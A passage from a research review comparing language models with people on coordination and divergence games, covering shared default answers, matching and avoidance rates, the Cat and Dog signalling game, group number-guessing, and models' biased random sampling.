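Parikh's result looks like the opposite. Of the 105 models, 25 normally reason but let the user turn reasoning off. Their average score was 1.54 bits with reasoning on and 2.10 bits with it off. Reasoning made the answers more conventional in 22 of the 25.

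The two results measure different things, so both could be right. A model that reasons might repeat itself less but still give the same answers as other models. This may not resolve the conflict, though, because in the same survey the models that varied most from run to run also tended to differ most from the other models. Switching reasoning on and off within one model is the better test of what reasoning does, and its results do not support the idea that reasoning makes answers more varied.

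### Wording, nationality and the picking prompt

Each question in the experiment had a single wording, and a synonym can change the answers a great deal. When Parikh asked for "a gemstone", the models divided among diamond (30%), sapphire (27%), ruby (21%) and emerald (14%), which gives an agreement rate of about 0.23. When 44 of the models were asked for "a precious stone", 88% of the answers were diamond, which gives a rate of at least 0.77. This increase in the agreement rate is larger than the average gap between models and people.

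Other changes of wording have very little effect. Without the instruction to reply with one word, oak still made up about 95% of the answers for trees, and blue around 80% of those for colours. Averaging over twelve questions evens out some of these effects, but the 58% figure still comes from one set of wordings. The direction of the result is more certain, because it holds in nearly all of the 20 categories in which Parikh compared models with people, and where the norms used different wording, the models responded to the same wording as the students.

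How much a model's choices vary can also depend on the language of the request. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, told seven models from 2025 and 2026 to choose at random among equivalent options, 50 times per item and without reasoning. They scored the spread of the choices from 0 (always the same choice) to 1 (perfectly even). On text items in English, scores ranged from 0.11 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.78 for Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi's score fell to 0.18 in Chinese. GPT-5.1 chose heads in 84% of its coin tosses in English and 54% in Chinese. No people took this test, so it can't show how the models compare with them, but it does show that recent models can have strong defaults even when told to choose at random.

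People's answers reflect the American sample. Ford was the most common car maker, and Chicago and Houston were among the top five cities. A more international sample would probably have agreed less, widening the gap between people and models. The incentives probably raised people's agreement too. People in the picking group had a 50% chance of the one-dollar bonus if all their answers were valid, which gave them a reason to choose something safe and well known.

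The instructions also differed in wording. People read requests such as "Write down a letter from the English alphabet", whereas the models' prompts began with "Please name". Given how much "precious stone" changed the models' answers, this difference could affect individual questions, but there is no obvious reason it would make the models agree more on most of them.

The models also wrote much less reasoning when picking, where the prompt did not tell them to think thoroughly. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote no reasoning when picking but about 4,000 sentences in the coordination game, and Llama 3.3 went from none to about 2,000. Their picking rates therefore reflect quick answers. This matters less for the comparison with people than for the comparison between picking and playing, because people in the picking group weren't told to think thoroughly either. With more thought, the models' 58% might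 have been closer to the 46% of the eight models that reasoned anyway, or it might have been higher if thinking leads to more conventional answers. Even 46% is more than three times the human rate.

### Tasks where models vary as much as people

Most other recent comparisons also find that models are more alike than people. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) compared six models with human authors on writing maths problems and giving feedback on essays. On one measure of similarity, the models' maths problems were 41% to 112% more alike than the human ones. Models also overused the forms that people use most. For example, 73% of the models' feedback comments contained a command, compared with 47% of the human ones. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) found that, in a game about racing to develop AI, a model could resemble one type of human player without reproducing the range of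 strategies among 341 people.

The best-documented exceptions come from small models. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) compared four models with people on three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked the model to choose one of the listed answers. The researchers divided the model's agreement rate by that of respondents from the same group, so a ratio of 1 means equal variety. Three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was the closest to 1 before fine-tuning.

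In a second test, the same four models wrote Python programs for problems that human programmers had already solved. Skobelev and colleagues compared the structure of the programs, ignoring names and formatting. Both Gemma models wrote programs that were more alike than the human ones, and both Qwen models wrote more varied ones. The lowest ratio was 0.74. Some of the Qwen models' extra variety may come from mistakes, because the human programs were all accepted solutions, whereas the models' programs only had to be readable as Python.

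*Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) reports a weaker exception. It compared the emotions that people and models report in social situations. Overall, people used a wider range in every category of emotion. But when answering as someone from Mexico or Chile, Phi and Qwen showed at least as much variety as people in friendly feelings.

*Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) also provides mixed evidence. In it, people and models completed sentences and gave word associations. People's responses used their vocabulary most evenly on both sentence tasks and second most evenly on word association, behind Gemini 2.5 at a high temperature. On a measure of concentration, which is closer to the agreement rate, people were only average among the groups. But both measures count words, so on the sentence tasks a model could appear varied by phrasing the same idea in different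 ways.

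## Testing whether models can match each other

Models start a coordination game with the advantage of shared defaults. It is less obvious whether they gain anything more by taking the other player into account. People do gain from this, as Mehta and colleagues showed, and Ballestero and colleagues measured the gain for both groups on their twelve questions:

| Pair of players | Agreement when picking | Agreement when matching | Gain in points |
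|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 17 |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 16 |
| Two runs of one model | 58% | 72% | 14 |

The gains are nearly equal, so the models' lead over people comes almost entirely from baseline similarity. Two runs of one model were 44 points ahead of two people when matching didn't matter and 41 points ahead when it did. For two different models, the lead was 23 points when matching didn't matter and 22 when it did.

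This comparison slightly understates how well the models adapted, because they had less room to improve. People closed 20% of the gap between their baseline and perfect agreement, while different models closed 25% and runs of the same model closed 33%. By that measure, the models adapted at least as well as people did.

### The answers that changed

On half of the questions, the models' favourite answer changed between picking and matching, so any rise in agreement there didn't come from models simply giving their defaults more consistently. The number 1 rose from 5.8% of their number choices when picking to 78.8% when matching, and the letter E rose from 7.8% to 50.1% of their letter choices. Tokyo, their favourite city when picking, fell from 44.7% to 7.7%, and Paris became the favourite.

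The table below pools all 16 models and, as before, estimates agreement from the five most common answers.

| Question | Models' favourite when matching | People's favourite when matching | Models' agreement, picking → matching | People's agreement, picking → matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car maker | Toyota 97.8% | Ford 47.0% | 0.85 → 0.96 | 0.15 → 0.30 |
| Flower | rose 93.5% | rose 84.0% | 0.52 → 0.88 | 0.28 → 0.71 |
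| Colour | blue 81.5% | blue 60.0% | 0.61 → 0.70 | 0.24 → 0.45 |
| Positive number | 1 78.8% | 2 33.0% | 0.26 → 0.64 | 0.08 → 0.18 |
| Food | pizza 74.5% | pizza 43.0% | 0.32 → 0.59 | 0.07 → 0.21 |
| Letter | E 50.1% | A 73.0% | 0.13 → 0.47 | 0.20 → 0.54 |
| Shape | circle 62.7% | square 49.0% | 0.27 → 0.45 | 0.22 → 0.34 |
| Character trait | honesty 56.7% | honesty 31.6% | 0.14 → 0.38 | 0.05 → 0.12 |
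| City | Paris 53.3% | New York 50.0% | 0.36 → 0.37 | 0.04 → 0.31 |
| Month | January 51.0% | November 36.0% | 0.15 → 0.30 | 0.06 → 0.22 |
| Athlete | LeBron James 37.0% | Michael Jordan 28.3% | 0.48 → 0.29 | 0.10 → 0.14 |
| Disease | influenza 32.9% | cancer 51.0% | 0.19 → 0.20 | 0.12 → 0.29 |

The number question is the clearest case of Schelling salience. The models chose 1 more reliably than the people in this experiment, only 22% of whom did.

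Trying to match helps less when two rules give different answers. For example, when choosing a letter, models could pick A because it comes first in the alphabet, or E because it is the most common letter in English text. The models split almost evenly, with 50.1% for E and 46.3% for A, and agreed less than people, most of whom chose A.

On the athlete question, trying to match made the pooled models agree less. LeBron James made up 67.6% of their answers when they were picking but 37.0% when they were trying to match, while Lionel Messi rose from 13.9% to 33.5%. Some models may have aimed for the best-known American athlete and others for the best-known athlete worldwide, both of which are sensible guesses about what another player would choose.

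People could also use the date, which the models' prompts did not mention. November rose from 11.4% of their answers to 36%, probably because the experiment took place on 24 November.

### Whether written reasoning explains the gain

Only the game prompts asked for thorough thinking, so extra deliberation could explain some of the gain, but a comparison of individual models suggests that it doesn't explain all of it. The last two columns give the approximate number of sentences of visible reasoning per reply.

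| Model | Agreement when picking | Agreement when matching | Sentences when picking | Sentences when matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's Llama 70B | 0.37 | 0.74 | 17 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.61 | 0.85 | 22 | 35 |
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.92 | 0.92 | under 1 | under 1 |
| Phi-4 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0 | 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0 | 5 |
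| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0 | 7 |

GPT-4o gained 20 points without writing any reasoning. The description of the game was enough to change its answers.

Twelve of the 16 models matched more often when matching was the aim. Gemma's rate did not change but was still the highest. The three models whose rates fell all went from giving no reasoning to writing several sentences of it per reply. Llama 3.3 made the same change and its rate rose, so reasoning doesn't always lower the rate. But Claude Sonnet 4 already matched itself 89% of the time, and a model with such consistent default choices has little to gain from reconsidering them.

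Models' strategic reasoning also increased much more than their agreement did in the coordination game. Ballestero and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash label the main strategy in each reasoning text. The most common labels there were secondary and Schelling salience. The share of texts with this kind of strategic reasoning was 68 points higher than in the picking task, but agreement was only 14 points higher. Two runs can both contain reasoning about choosing what the other will choose and still produce different answers.

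### Questions on which people catch up

The models' advantage is smaller on questions with a fixed list of options. Aharon and colleagues used 28 questions that Bardsley and colleagues had put to people, 14 in Amsterdam and 14 in Nottingham. The scores below are on the normalised index, where 1 is the level of chance:

| Players | Picking | Guessing the other's choice | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
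| People, Amsterdam questions | 1.12 | 1.27 | 1.85 |
| Three Llama models | 2.02 | 1.79 | 2.24 |
| Two Qwen models | 1.77 | 1.82 | 1.92 |
| People, Nottingham questions | 1.20 | 1.98 | 2.18 |
| Three Llama models | 2.21 | 2.01 | 2.50 |
| Two Qwen models | 1.99 | 2.11 | 2.14 |

People scored close to chance when picking and improved greatly when they tried to match. The models scored much higher than people when picking but improved less. When Aharon and colleagues pooled these five models with two from OpenAI, people were clearly better at matching on the Nottingham questions. That result depends on combining models from different developers, though, because the Llama models on their own scored higher than people.

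One Nottingham question offered a choice of champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing. People's agreement rate rose from 29% when picking to 87% when trying to match, because most of them then chose money. The models' rate was 56% when picking and 54% when trying to match, and chocolate was their most common choice. Their rate dropped to 38% when they had to guess the other player's choice.

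Another list consisted of Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People trying to match mostly chose Florida, while the models tended to choose whichever option came first. When the prompt recommended choosing an option entirely different from the others, the models nearly always chose Ontario, the only place outside the United States. Their matching score rose to 2.86, almost equal to people's 2.88, but models that choose Ontario will seldom match people, since most people choose Florida.

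Aharon and colleagues measured this problem by mixing people's answers with those of GPT-oss-120B. On the Nottingham matching questions, the mixed group scored 0.87 lower than people alone. So when models coordinate well with each other, that is only weak evidence that they will coordinate with people.

The models coordinated better with a prompt about culture. It told the model that it was from Nottingham, that its partner was a person from Nottingham, and that it should choose what the two of them would like to do or obtain. With this prompt, the pooled models did as well as people or better on both sets of questions. On a question about times of the week, the models had split between two answers, but with the prompt nearly all of them chose Saturday night, which was also people's choice.

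The prompt may work by changing the models' default choices rather than by improving their reasoning about a partner. The picking version, which also mentioned Nottingham but not a partner, raised the Qwen models' picking score from 1.99 to 2.47. Their matching score rose less, from 2.14 to 2.31.

More reasoning effort did not clearly improve matching, and it could make a model's answers less obvious. Given a list of years, people guessing a partner's choice mostly said 2000. With the culture prompt and high reasoning effort, GPT-oss-120B often chose 1978, the year the football club Nottingham Forest won the league.

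### Cat and Dog

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) studies several coordination problems in which no answer stands out. "Zero-shot" means that the players cannot practise together or agree on a convention first.

In their main example, Cat and Dog, a wall separates two players called Alice and Bob. Alice sees an animal on her side, which is equally likely to be a cat or a dog. She can turn on a light on Bob's side, leave it off, remove the wall or end the game. If she doesn't end it, Bob can guess the animal or decline to guess. The players share the reward:

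| What happens | Joint reward |
|---|---|
| Alice ends the game | 1 |
| Alice removes the wall and Bob names the animal he sees | −5 + 10 = 5 |
| Alice uses the light and Bob guesses correctly | 10 |
| Alice uses the light and Bob guesses wrongly | −10 |
| Alice uses the light and Bob declines to guess | 0.5 |

The light would convey the animal perfectly if both players used the same code. But two codes work equally well: on for cat and off for dog, or the reverse. Choosing between them is itself a coordination game with two options.

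Suppose Bob reads the light as Alice intends with probability *q*, and then guesses. The expected reward is

10*q* − 10(1 − *q*) = 20*q* − 10

The expected reward is more than 5 only if *q* is above 75%. If a player has no reason to expect one code over the other, *q* is 50% and the expected reward is zero. Players who have not agreed on anything do best by removing the wall, which guarantees 5.

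Many models used the light anyway. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and wrote that nothing favoured either code. It then paired the light being on with the cat, reasoning that an action usually goes with the first option. GPT-5.2 played Bob and took the light to mean a dog, because it saw the light as an active warning. Both models presented their code as the usual one. It is easy to find a plausible reason for either code, so having one is little help in predicting what another player will do.

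Other models sent no usable signal. Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral 14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking consistently turned on the light whichever animal Alice saw. When Grok played with itself, it averaged −0.75, far below the safe payoff of 5.

Gemini 3 Pro did succeed with itself because it used the same code in both roles. Hayler and colleagues tested whether other models could do this by telling them that their partner was an identical instance. This information reduced how often GPT-5.2 removed the wall from about 75% to about 5%. The model always turned on the light instead, relying on a shared code that it didn't have.

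Larger models and more reasoning gave mixed results. Qwen3-14B usually made the safe choice, unlike the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.2 with low reasoning effort to 0.9 with high effort. In contrast, the share of games in which Claude Opus 5 removed the wall rose from 0% with low effort to 74% with high effort, while GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 11%.

In a later round with Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2, pairs of different models averaged 2.9. Each pair played only five games in each role, so the individual scores are unreliable, but the average is below what the safe choice guarantees. Hayler and colleagues then added a short rule to every prompt telling models to avoid actions that depend on an arbitrary convention. With this rule, every pairing scored exactly 5.

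The rule lowers scores when players could otherwise build a convention over time. In a ten-round version, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged about 96 points when paired with itself without the rule. With the rule, it took the safe choice every round and scored 50.

The study shows that models often fail to recognise when they have no focal point. It doesn't show that people would do better, because no people played Cat and Dog in it.

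### Adjusting to a group

In repeated games, players can also coordinate by responding to earlier rounds. In an early study, *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-4 play with a partner who alternated between two options, one better for GPT-4 and the other better for the partner. GPT-4 kept choosing the option that was better for itself, so it matched its partner only half the time. It did better when prompted to predict the partner's move before choosing.

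*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compared people and models in a larger group game called Group Binary Search. Each player submits a number, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. After each round, all players receive the same feedback, either the size of the error or only its direction. They never see each other's numbers. A session has ten games of at most 15 rounds each.

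The human data came from an experiment Roberts and Goldstone published in 2011. Maini and colleagues reproduced its 18 sessions, with groups of 2 to 17 players, using four models from 2024 and 2025. They tested seven combinations of model and prompt. The table shows the average number of rounds to a solution, counting unsolved games as 15 rounds.

| Feedback and group size | People | Fastest model | Slowest model |
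|---|---|---|---|
| Size of error, 2–3 players | 4.3 | 5.0 | 11.3 |
| Size of error, 4–7 players | 8.7 | 8.1 | 15.0 |
| Size of error, 10–17 players | 11.1 | 11.6 | 15.0 |
| Direction only, 2–3 players | 9.3 | 6.7 | 9.0 |
| Direction only, 4–7 players | 10.8 | 7.6 | 12.5 |
| Direction only, 10–17 players | 12.9 | 12.4 | 14.6 |

In the smallest groups, though, all the models were faster than people when the feedback gave only the direction of the error. Knowing the size of the error helped people at every group size, but several models did worse with it.

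Similar players can easily overcorrect in this game. If three players are 30 short in total and each adds 30, they end up 60 over. If each then subtracts 60, they are 120 short. With *n* players who all correct the full error, the new error is (1 − *n*) times the old one, so with three or more players the error grows every round.

Real groups were less extreme. People's combined adjustment was on average about 77% of what was needed, so they approached the target gradually. The models' combined adjustment averaged about 139%, so they tended to overshoot.

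People also changed their numbers less often as they got closer to the target, whereas models kept switching. In the large groups, 19% of people kept one number for an entire game, which left fewer players to coordinate. No model did this. People also generally got faster over the ten games, but most models improved little or not at all.

Mixing different models in a group did not help. Their numbers varied more, but the models did not divide the work. Maini and colleagues had more success using reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-14B to keep its previous number more often, raising the rate in stages from nearly 0% to nearly 100%. Versions in the middle of that range often solved the most games. A group can't correct its error if no player changes its number, so it helps when some players keep their numbers while others adjust.

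### When shared defaults are enough

Two more games from Hayler and colleagues help show when similar models will coordinate. In these games, each model wrote a program for both roles before play began, and the researchers then paired programs from different models.

In both versions of the card game Tiny Hanabi, the first player holds card 1 or 2 and signals it by playing A, B or C. In one version, playing A for 1 and C for 2 earns the maximum of 10, and so does the reverse. The models converged on the first code, which follows alphabetical order, and programs from different models averaged 9.5. In the other version, only the reversed code always earns 10. Some programs used it, others kept to alphabetical order, and the average fell to 6.5.

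In Cat and Dog, the same kind of pairing averaged −0.5. Ordering the labels did not lead all programs to the same code. Some paired the cat with the light being on, while others treated off and on as 0 and 1 and paired the cat with off. Translation can also change the alphabetical order, since in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

Shared defaults therefore work best when all players see the same labels, one answer or rule clearly stands out, and the payoffs don't favour a different one. The game must also require players to give the same answer, rather than take different roles as in Group Binary Search. The number of options matters much less than it would if players chose at random. Different models nearly always match when they can name any car maker, but they often fail to agree on which of two animals a light stands for.

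## Testing whether models can avoid each other

A player who chooses uniformly at random from *n* options wins the divergence game with probability (*n* − 1)/*n*, even against an opponent who is trying to match that choice. Ballestero and colleagues prove that no strategy can guarantee more, because every choice has a 1/*n* chance of matching an opponent who randomises uniformly.

If a model always gives its default answer, two copies of it will pick the same option every time, no matter how many options there are. Two different models can avoid each other every time without randomness if their defaults differ.

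### More than two players

Randomising gets less reliable as the group grows. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, give the probability that *N* players all choose different options when each draws independently from the same distribution *p*:

P(all differ) = *N*! × *e*ₙ(*p*), with *e*ₙ taken at *N*

Multiplying the probabilities within every possible set of *N* different options and adding up the results gives *e*. The factor *N*! is the number of ways the players can divide a set among themselves. For two players, the formula reduces to one minus the agreement rate.

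Concentration always hurts. Suppose some probability moves between two options, A and B, while everything else stays fixed. Sets that contain neither option contribute the same as before. Sets that contain exactly one of them depend, taken together, only on the sum of the two probabilities, which hasn't changed. Sets that contain both depend on the product, which is largest when A and B are equally likely. Evening out any two options therefore never lowers the chance of success, and the uniform distribution is the best one:

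maximum P(all differ) = (1 − 1/*n*)(1 − 2/*n*) … (1 − (*N* − 1)/*n*)

Players choosing letters of the alphabet perfectly at random would reach this maximum, which is 96% with two players, 89% with three and 41% with seven.

### How often players collided

People came close to the ideal in the experiment by Ballestero and colleagues, and models did not:

| Pair of players | Agreement when picking | Agreement when trying to differ | Share of baseline removed |
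|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 3.5% | 75% |
| Two different models | 37% | 9% | 76% |
| Two runs of one model | 58% | 27% | 53% |

When trying to avoid each other, two different models reduced their agreement by about the same proportion as people did. They still made the same choice more than twice as often as people, because their baseline agreement was higher. Two runs of one model reduced their agreement by only about half and made the same choice in more than a quarter of games.

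The average for runs of one model hides large differences:

| Model | Agreement when picking | Agreement when trying to differ | Sentences of reasoning when trying to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.65 | 0.11 | 179 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.61 | 0.12 | 32 |
| o4-mini | 0.57 | 0.14 | 4 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 0.59 | 0.24 | 342 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.89 | 0.26 | 7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.68 | 0.32 | 3 |
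| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.66 | 0.42 | under 1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.92 | 0.93 | under 1 |

Gemma 3 hardly responded to the incentives, with an agreement rate of 92% or 93% in all three versions of the experiment. The average for the other 15 models is 23%, still far above the human rate. Claude Sonnet 4 had defaults nearly as strong as Gemma 3's but moved away from them, so a high baseline doesn't make collisions inevitable. Still, pairs of models that agreed more when picking also tended to collide more.

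The eight models that wrote substantial reasoning even when picking averaged 0.17 in the divergence game, and the other eight averaged 0.38, or 0.30 without Gemma. Phi-4-Reasoning wrote the most but did worse than the other seven in its group, so more reasoning doesn't always help.

Ballestero and colleagues report that fifty people gave an average of 31.8 different answers per question when picking and 19.5 when trying to differ, but these figures are almost certainly the wrong way round. In the picking task, people's five favourite answers were so common that fifty people could have given at most about 22 different answers on average. The correct figures are therefore probably about 20 when picking and 32 when trying to differ. The most varied model in the divergence game, o4-mini, gave about 24, so no model matched people's variety.

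### Moving to a new favourite

The answers show where the models went wrong. The agreement rates below pool all 16 models and count only the five most common answers.

| Question | Models' favourite when trying to differ | People's favourite when trying to differ | Models' agreement, picking → trying to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | Q 32.7% | A 7.3% | 0.13 → 0.15 |
| Month | September 29.8% | February 16.7% | 0.15 → 0.14 |
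| Colour | teal 26.5% | purple 11.5% | 0.61 → 0.11 |
| Character trait | empathy 19.9% | honesty 20.2% | 0.14 → 0.09 |
| Shape | pentagon 19.9% | triangle 15.8% | 0.27 → 0.07 |
| Car maker | Volvo 14.4% | Ford 11.6% | 0.85 → 0.07 |
| City | Kyoto and Ulaanbaatar, 16.6% each | Oslo 3.3% | 0.36 → 0.06 |
| Positive number | 7 14.8% | 8 12.5% | 0.26 → 0.05 |
| Athlete | LeBron James 13.4% | LeBron James 7.4% | 0.48 → 0.03 |
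| Flower | sunflower 10.4% | rose 9.5% | 0.52 → 0.03 |
| Food | sushi 13.5% | pizza 7.3% | 0.32 → 0.03 |
| Disease | Whipple's disease 7.8% | cancer 9.5% | 0.19 → 0.02 |

On the letter question, the instruction to differ made the pooled models agree slightly more than they did when picking. They moved away from the obvious letters. A and E, which together made up nearly all of their answers in the coordination game, fell to 9.9% and less than 7.6%. But many of them moved to the same place. Q made up 32.7% of the answers, Z 12.7%, K 11.1% and X 7.6%. Together with A, these letters alone give an agreement rate of

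0.327² + 0.127² + 0.111² + 0.099² + 0.076² ≈ 0.15

Two players picking letters uniformly at random would match with probability 1/26, or about 0.04. Three players picking this way would all choose different letters 89% of the time, compared with about 60% if they drew from the models' distribution.

People spread out instead of moving to a new favourite. A was still their most common letter, but its share fell from 41.9% when they were picking to 7.3% when they were trying to differ. Rose, pizza, Ford and cancer also remained their favourites, with much smaller shares. This is closer to what a good randomiser does, because an obvious answer is as safe as any other if players choose it no more often than the rest. People didn't manage this on every question. The answer "honesty" was slightly more common when they were trying to differ than when they were picking.

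The models did about as well as people on diseases and flowers. They had the most trouble avoiding each other on letters and months, where there are few options and a known order or frequency can make one stand out.

### Why the right strategy produces collisions

The models' written reasoning usually fits the game. Ballestero and colleagues selected sentences with words such as "popular", "obscure" or "random" and used an embedding model to sort them by meaning, so that a sentence about avoiding a popular answer would not count as one about choosing it. In the divergence game, most of these sentences were about obscurity.

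Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled the strategies in the complete texts, and its labels show the same pattern. The most common labels in the divergence game were obscurity (deliberately choosing a rare answer) and higher-order obscurity (avoiding the rare answers that other players seeking rare answers would choose). The share of texts with such strategic reasoning was 68 points higher than in the picking task, but agreement was only 31 points lower.

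The gap arises because players who try to choose something obscure can settle on the same answer, just as players who try to choose something obvious can. Q stands out as one of the rarest letters in English, much as E does as the most common, so it is a focal point even when players need to choose different letters.

Thinking one step further doesn't solve the problem for copies. If a model expects its partner to say Q and switches to K, a partner that reasons the same way will also switch to K. A player who thinks exactly one step further than the other can avoid matching, but two copies tend to take the same number of steps. The same regress occurs in Schelling's department store example, except that here the players fail if they stop at the same point.

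Yuan and colleagues tested such predictions by giving two copies of Qwen3.5-35B ten rounds to collect eight targets. In one version, an agent could collect a target only if the other agent didn't choose it in the same round. Telling the agents to predict each other's next choice and respond to it, rather than simply to take the most useful action, raised the share of episodes they completed from 41% to 73%. But only about 30% of the predictions were correct, and seeing the other agent's earlier choices did not improve them. In a version where both agents had to choose the same target, more than 90% were correct.

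When two copies of a model try to choose differently, predicting each other's choice can lead them to choose the same thing. If each expects the other to take the red ball, both take the blue one, and both predictions are wrong. They may then revise their choices in the same way and match again.

The models could give other answers. When Ballestero and colleagues had them list many valid answers and then choose one at random, self-agreement was only 12%.

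### People also share obscure answers

People can also fail to avoid each other when they have few options. Heath, Ho and Berger (2006), in *Focal points in coordinated divergence*, gave people questions based on Schelling's puzzles and new ones about presidents, sports and music. Some participants tried to match each other, while others only had to avoid the first group's answers.

Avoiding the first group was easy. On average, the avoiders had an 82% chance of differing from two randomly chosen members of that group. When asked for a meeting place in New York, they named a delicatessen and a noodle shop, and their meeting times included 9:01 pm and 11:38 am. None of the other groups gave any of these answers.

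But the avoiders didn't have to avoid each other, and on some questions they would have failed to do so. Given a list of five US presidents, 63% of them chose James Buchanan, the most obscure. Two avoiders would have named the same president about 45% of the time, almost exactly as often as two people who were trying to match. An open question lets people choose places and numbers that few others would think of, while a short list may have only one obscure option. All twelve questions in Ballestero and colleagues' study were open, which probably helped the people who took part.

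People in a third group in the 2006 experiment had the harder task of matching each other while avoiding the majority, as members of a subculture might choose a style that sets them apart from the mainstream. They succeeded only 15.8% of the time. Heath and colleagues call this task coordinated divergence, but Ballestero and colleagues use the same term for the simpler game in which everyone tries to differ.

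Its members seemed to choose either the second most obvious option, such as Abraham Lincoln when the majority chose George Washington, or the opposite of the majority's answer. In a question about voting in a second ballot, 40% chose the candidate who had come last in the first. These two rules often give different answers, so even players who know which group they belong to may fail to choose the same answer.

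### Telling models who their partner is

A model might do better if told that its partner would reason the same way. The standard prompt described the partner as another language model. Ballestero and colleagues repeated both games with two other prompts, one that described the partner as a person using "an identical copy of you" and one that mentioned only another person.

| Change in agreement, in points | Coordination game | Divergence game |
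|---|---|---|
| Partner uses an identical copy | +1.7 (standard error 1.4) | −2.0 (standard error 2.4) |
| Partner is another person | +0.9 (standard error 1.1) | +1.2 (standard error 1.5) |

None of these average effects is statistically significant. The models did register the information, since they usually described the partner correctly when they mentioned it in their reasoning texts. The copy prompt also led them to reason more about randomising in the divergence game.

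The five models classed as non-reasoning did worse in the divergence game to begin with, but they improved when they learned that they were facing a copy, and their agreement fell substantially. The average over all the models moved by only two points, so the reasoning models must have improved little or done slightly worse.

Some of the improvement may come from longer reasoning. With the copy prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote about six times as many sentences of reasoning in the divergence game, and Phi-4 and Llama 3.3 wrote about twice as many. However, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote slightly fewer.

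Hayler and colleagues found that similar information did harm in Cat and Dog, where the players need a shared code. Qwen3-14B and OLMo-32B-Think had removed the wall, the safe choice, more than 95% of the time. After learning that their partner was an identical instance, they did so only about half the time when Alice saw a dog. The results may differ because a model that hears about a copy in Cat and Dog is more inclined to rely on a shared habit that it may not have, while in a divergence game it learns that its partner probably shares the habits it needs to avoid.

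### Newer models and the numbering of players

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, August 2026) tested 13 models in games against copies of themselves. Two were recent commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, and the other eleven were open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Each model received a prompt with a table of payoffs and a statement that its partner was the same model. One of the seven types of game was a divergence game with two to ten options.

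Each model stated a probability for every option, and the researchers calculated the expected payoff from these. They scored the result from −1 for the worst possible outcome to +1 for the best, with 0 for the worst equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy. In a plain divergence game, both players choose uniformly at random in that equilibrium, so a model could score 0 just by giving every option the same probability.

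Several small models did far worse. Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 4B and Gemma 2 9B scored below −0.5, which means that copies collided more than half the time in a plain divergence game. Poor sampling can't fully explain this, because the models only had to state equal probabilities, not draw from them. Model size did not predict success, and neither did the number of options across the two-player games as a whole.

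GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in the divergence game, and Gemini 3.5 Flash also did well. Copies of a model with identical prompts can't average scores this high. When each player picks one option, a pair scores +1 if their choices differ and −1 if they match. In a plain divergence game with *n* options, the choices of players with identical prompts match at least 1/*n* of the time, so their average score is at most 1 − 2/*n*. This limit is 0 with two options and 0.8 with ten, and it averages 0.57 over all the sizes tested. Players can't raise the limit by stating probabilities instead of picking one option.

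Something must therefore have distinguished GPT-5.6 Luna's two players. Sinishaw and colleagues write in their description of the method that they queried the two instances as Players 1 and 2, but in their discussion they say that the players had no index to break the tie. If the prompts did include the numbers, Player 1 could take the first option and Player 2 the second. The players could also choose differently based on whether they pick the row or the column of the payoff table.

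The experiment by Yuan and colleagues shows how much such a label can matter. At temperature 0, with instructions to divide the targets by role, copies with identical descriptions completed 0.7% of the episodes in which they had to differ. Calling them A0 and A1 raised this to 92.7%. In a simpler setup without those instructions, copies labelled Leader and Follower still completed no episodes at temperature 0. This fits the pattern in the two-player games if all 13 models had the same cues but only some used them.

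Games with more players were harder. Sinishaw and colleagues also had teams with a total of four to six players choose between shared resources that became less valuable as more players used them. With two options, DeepSeek-R1 14B scored 0.51 and Gemma 4 e4B 0.49, but eight of the eleven open models scored below 0. With three options, even those two scored slightly below 0. The researchers left out the commercial models because of the cost.

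The high two-player scores are good evidence that recent models can use a difference between players when there is one. They don't measure how often copies of these models would collide when separate users send the same request, because those copies may have no number or position to tell them apart.

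## Finding out why one model keeps giving the same answer

Copies of a model give the same answer because each chooses from the same few answers most of the time. The cause could be the software that samples the tokens, the model's own probabilities or a particular stage of its training. Researchers often look for the cause by asking models for random numbers, because every number in the range is valid and an ideal player would choose each equally often.

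Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o for a random integer from 1 to 100 in 200 separate calls at temperature 1. It answered 42 in 78% of them, and 85 of the 100 integers never appeared. They then repeated some requests with the favourite answer ruled out:

| Request | Favourite | Favourite after ruling out the first |
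|---|---|---|
| Integer from 1 to 100 | 42 (78%) | 37 (52%) |
| Integer from 1 to 10 | 7 (97%) | 3 (71%) |
| Letter | G (47%) | K (16%) |
| Coin toss | heads (85%) | not tested |

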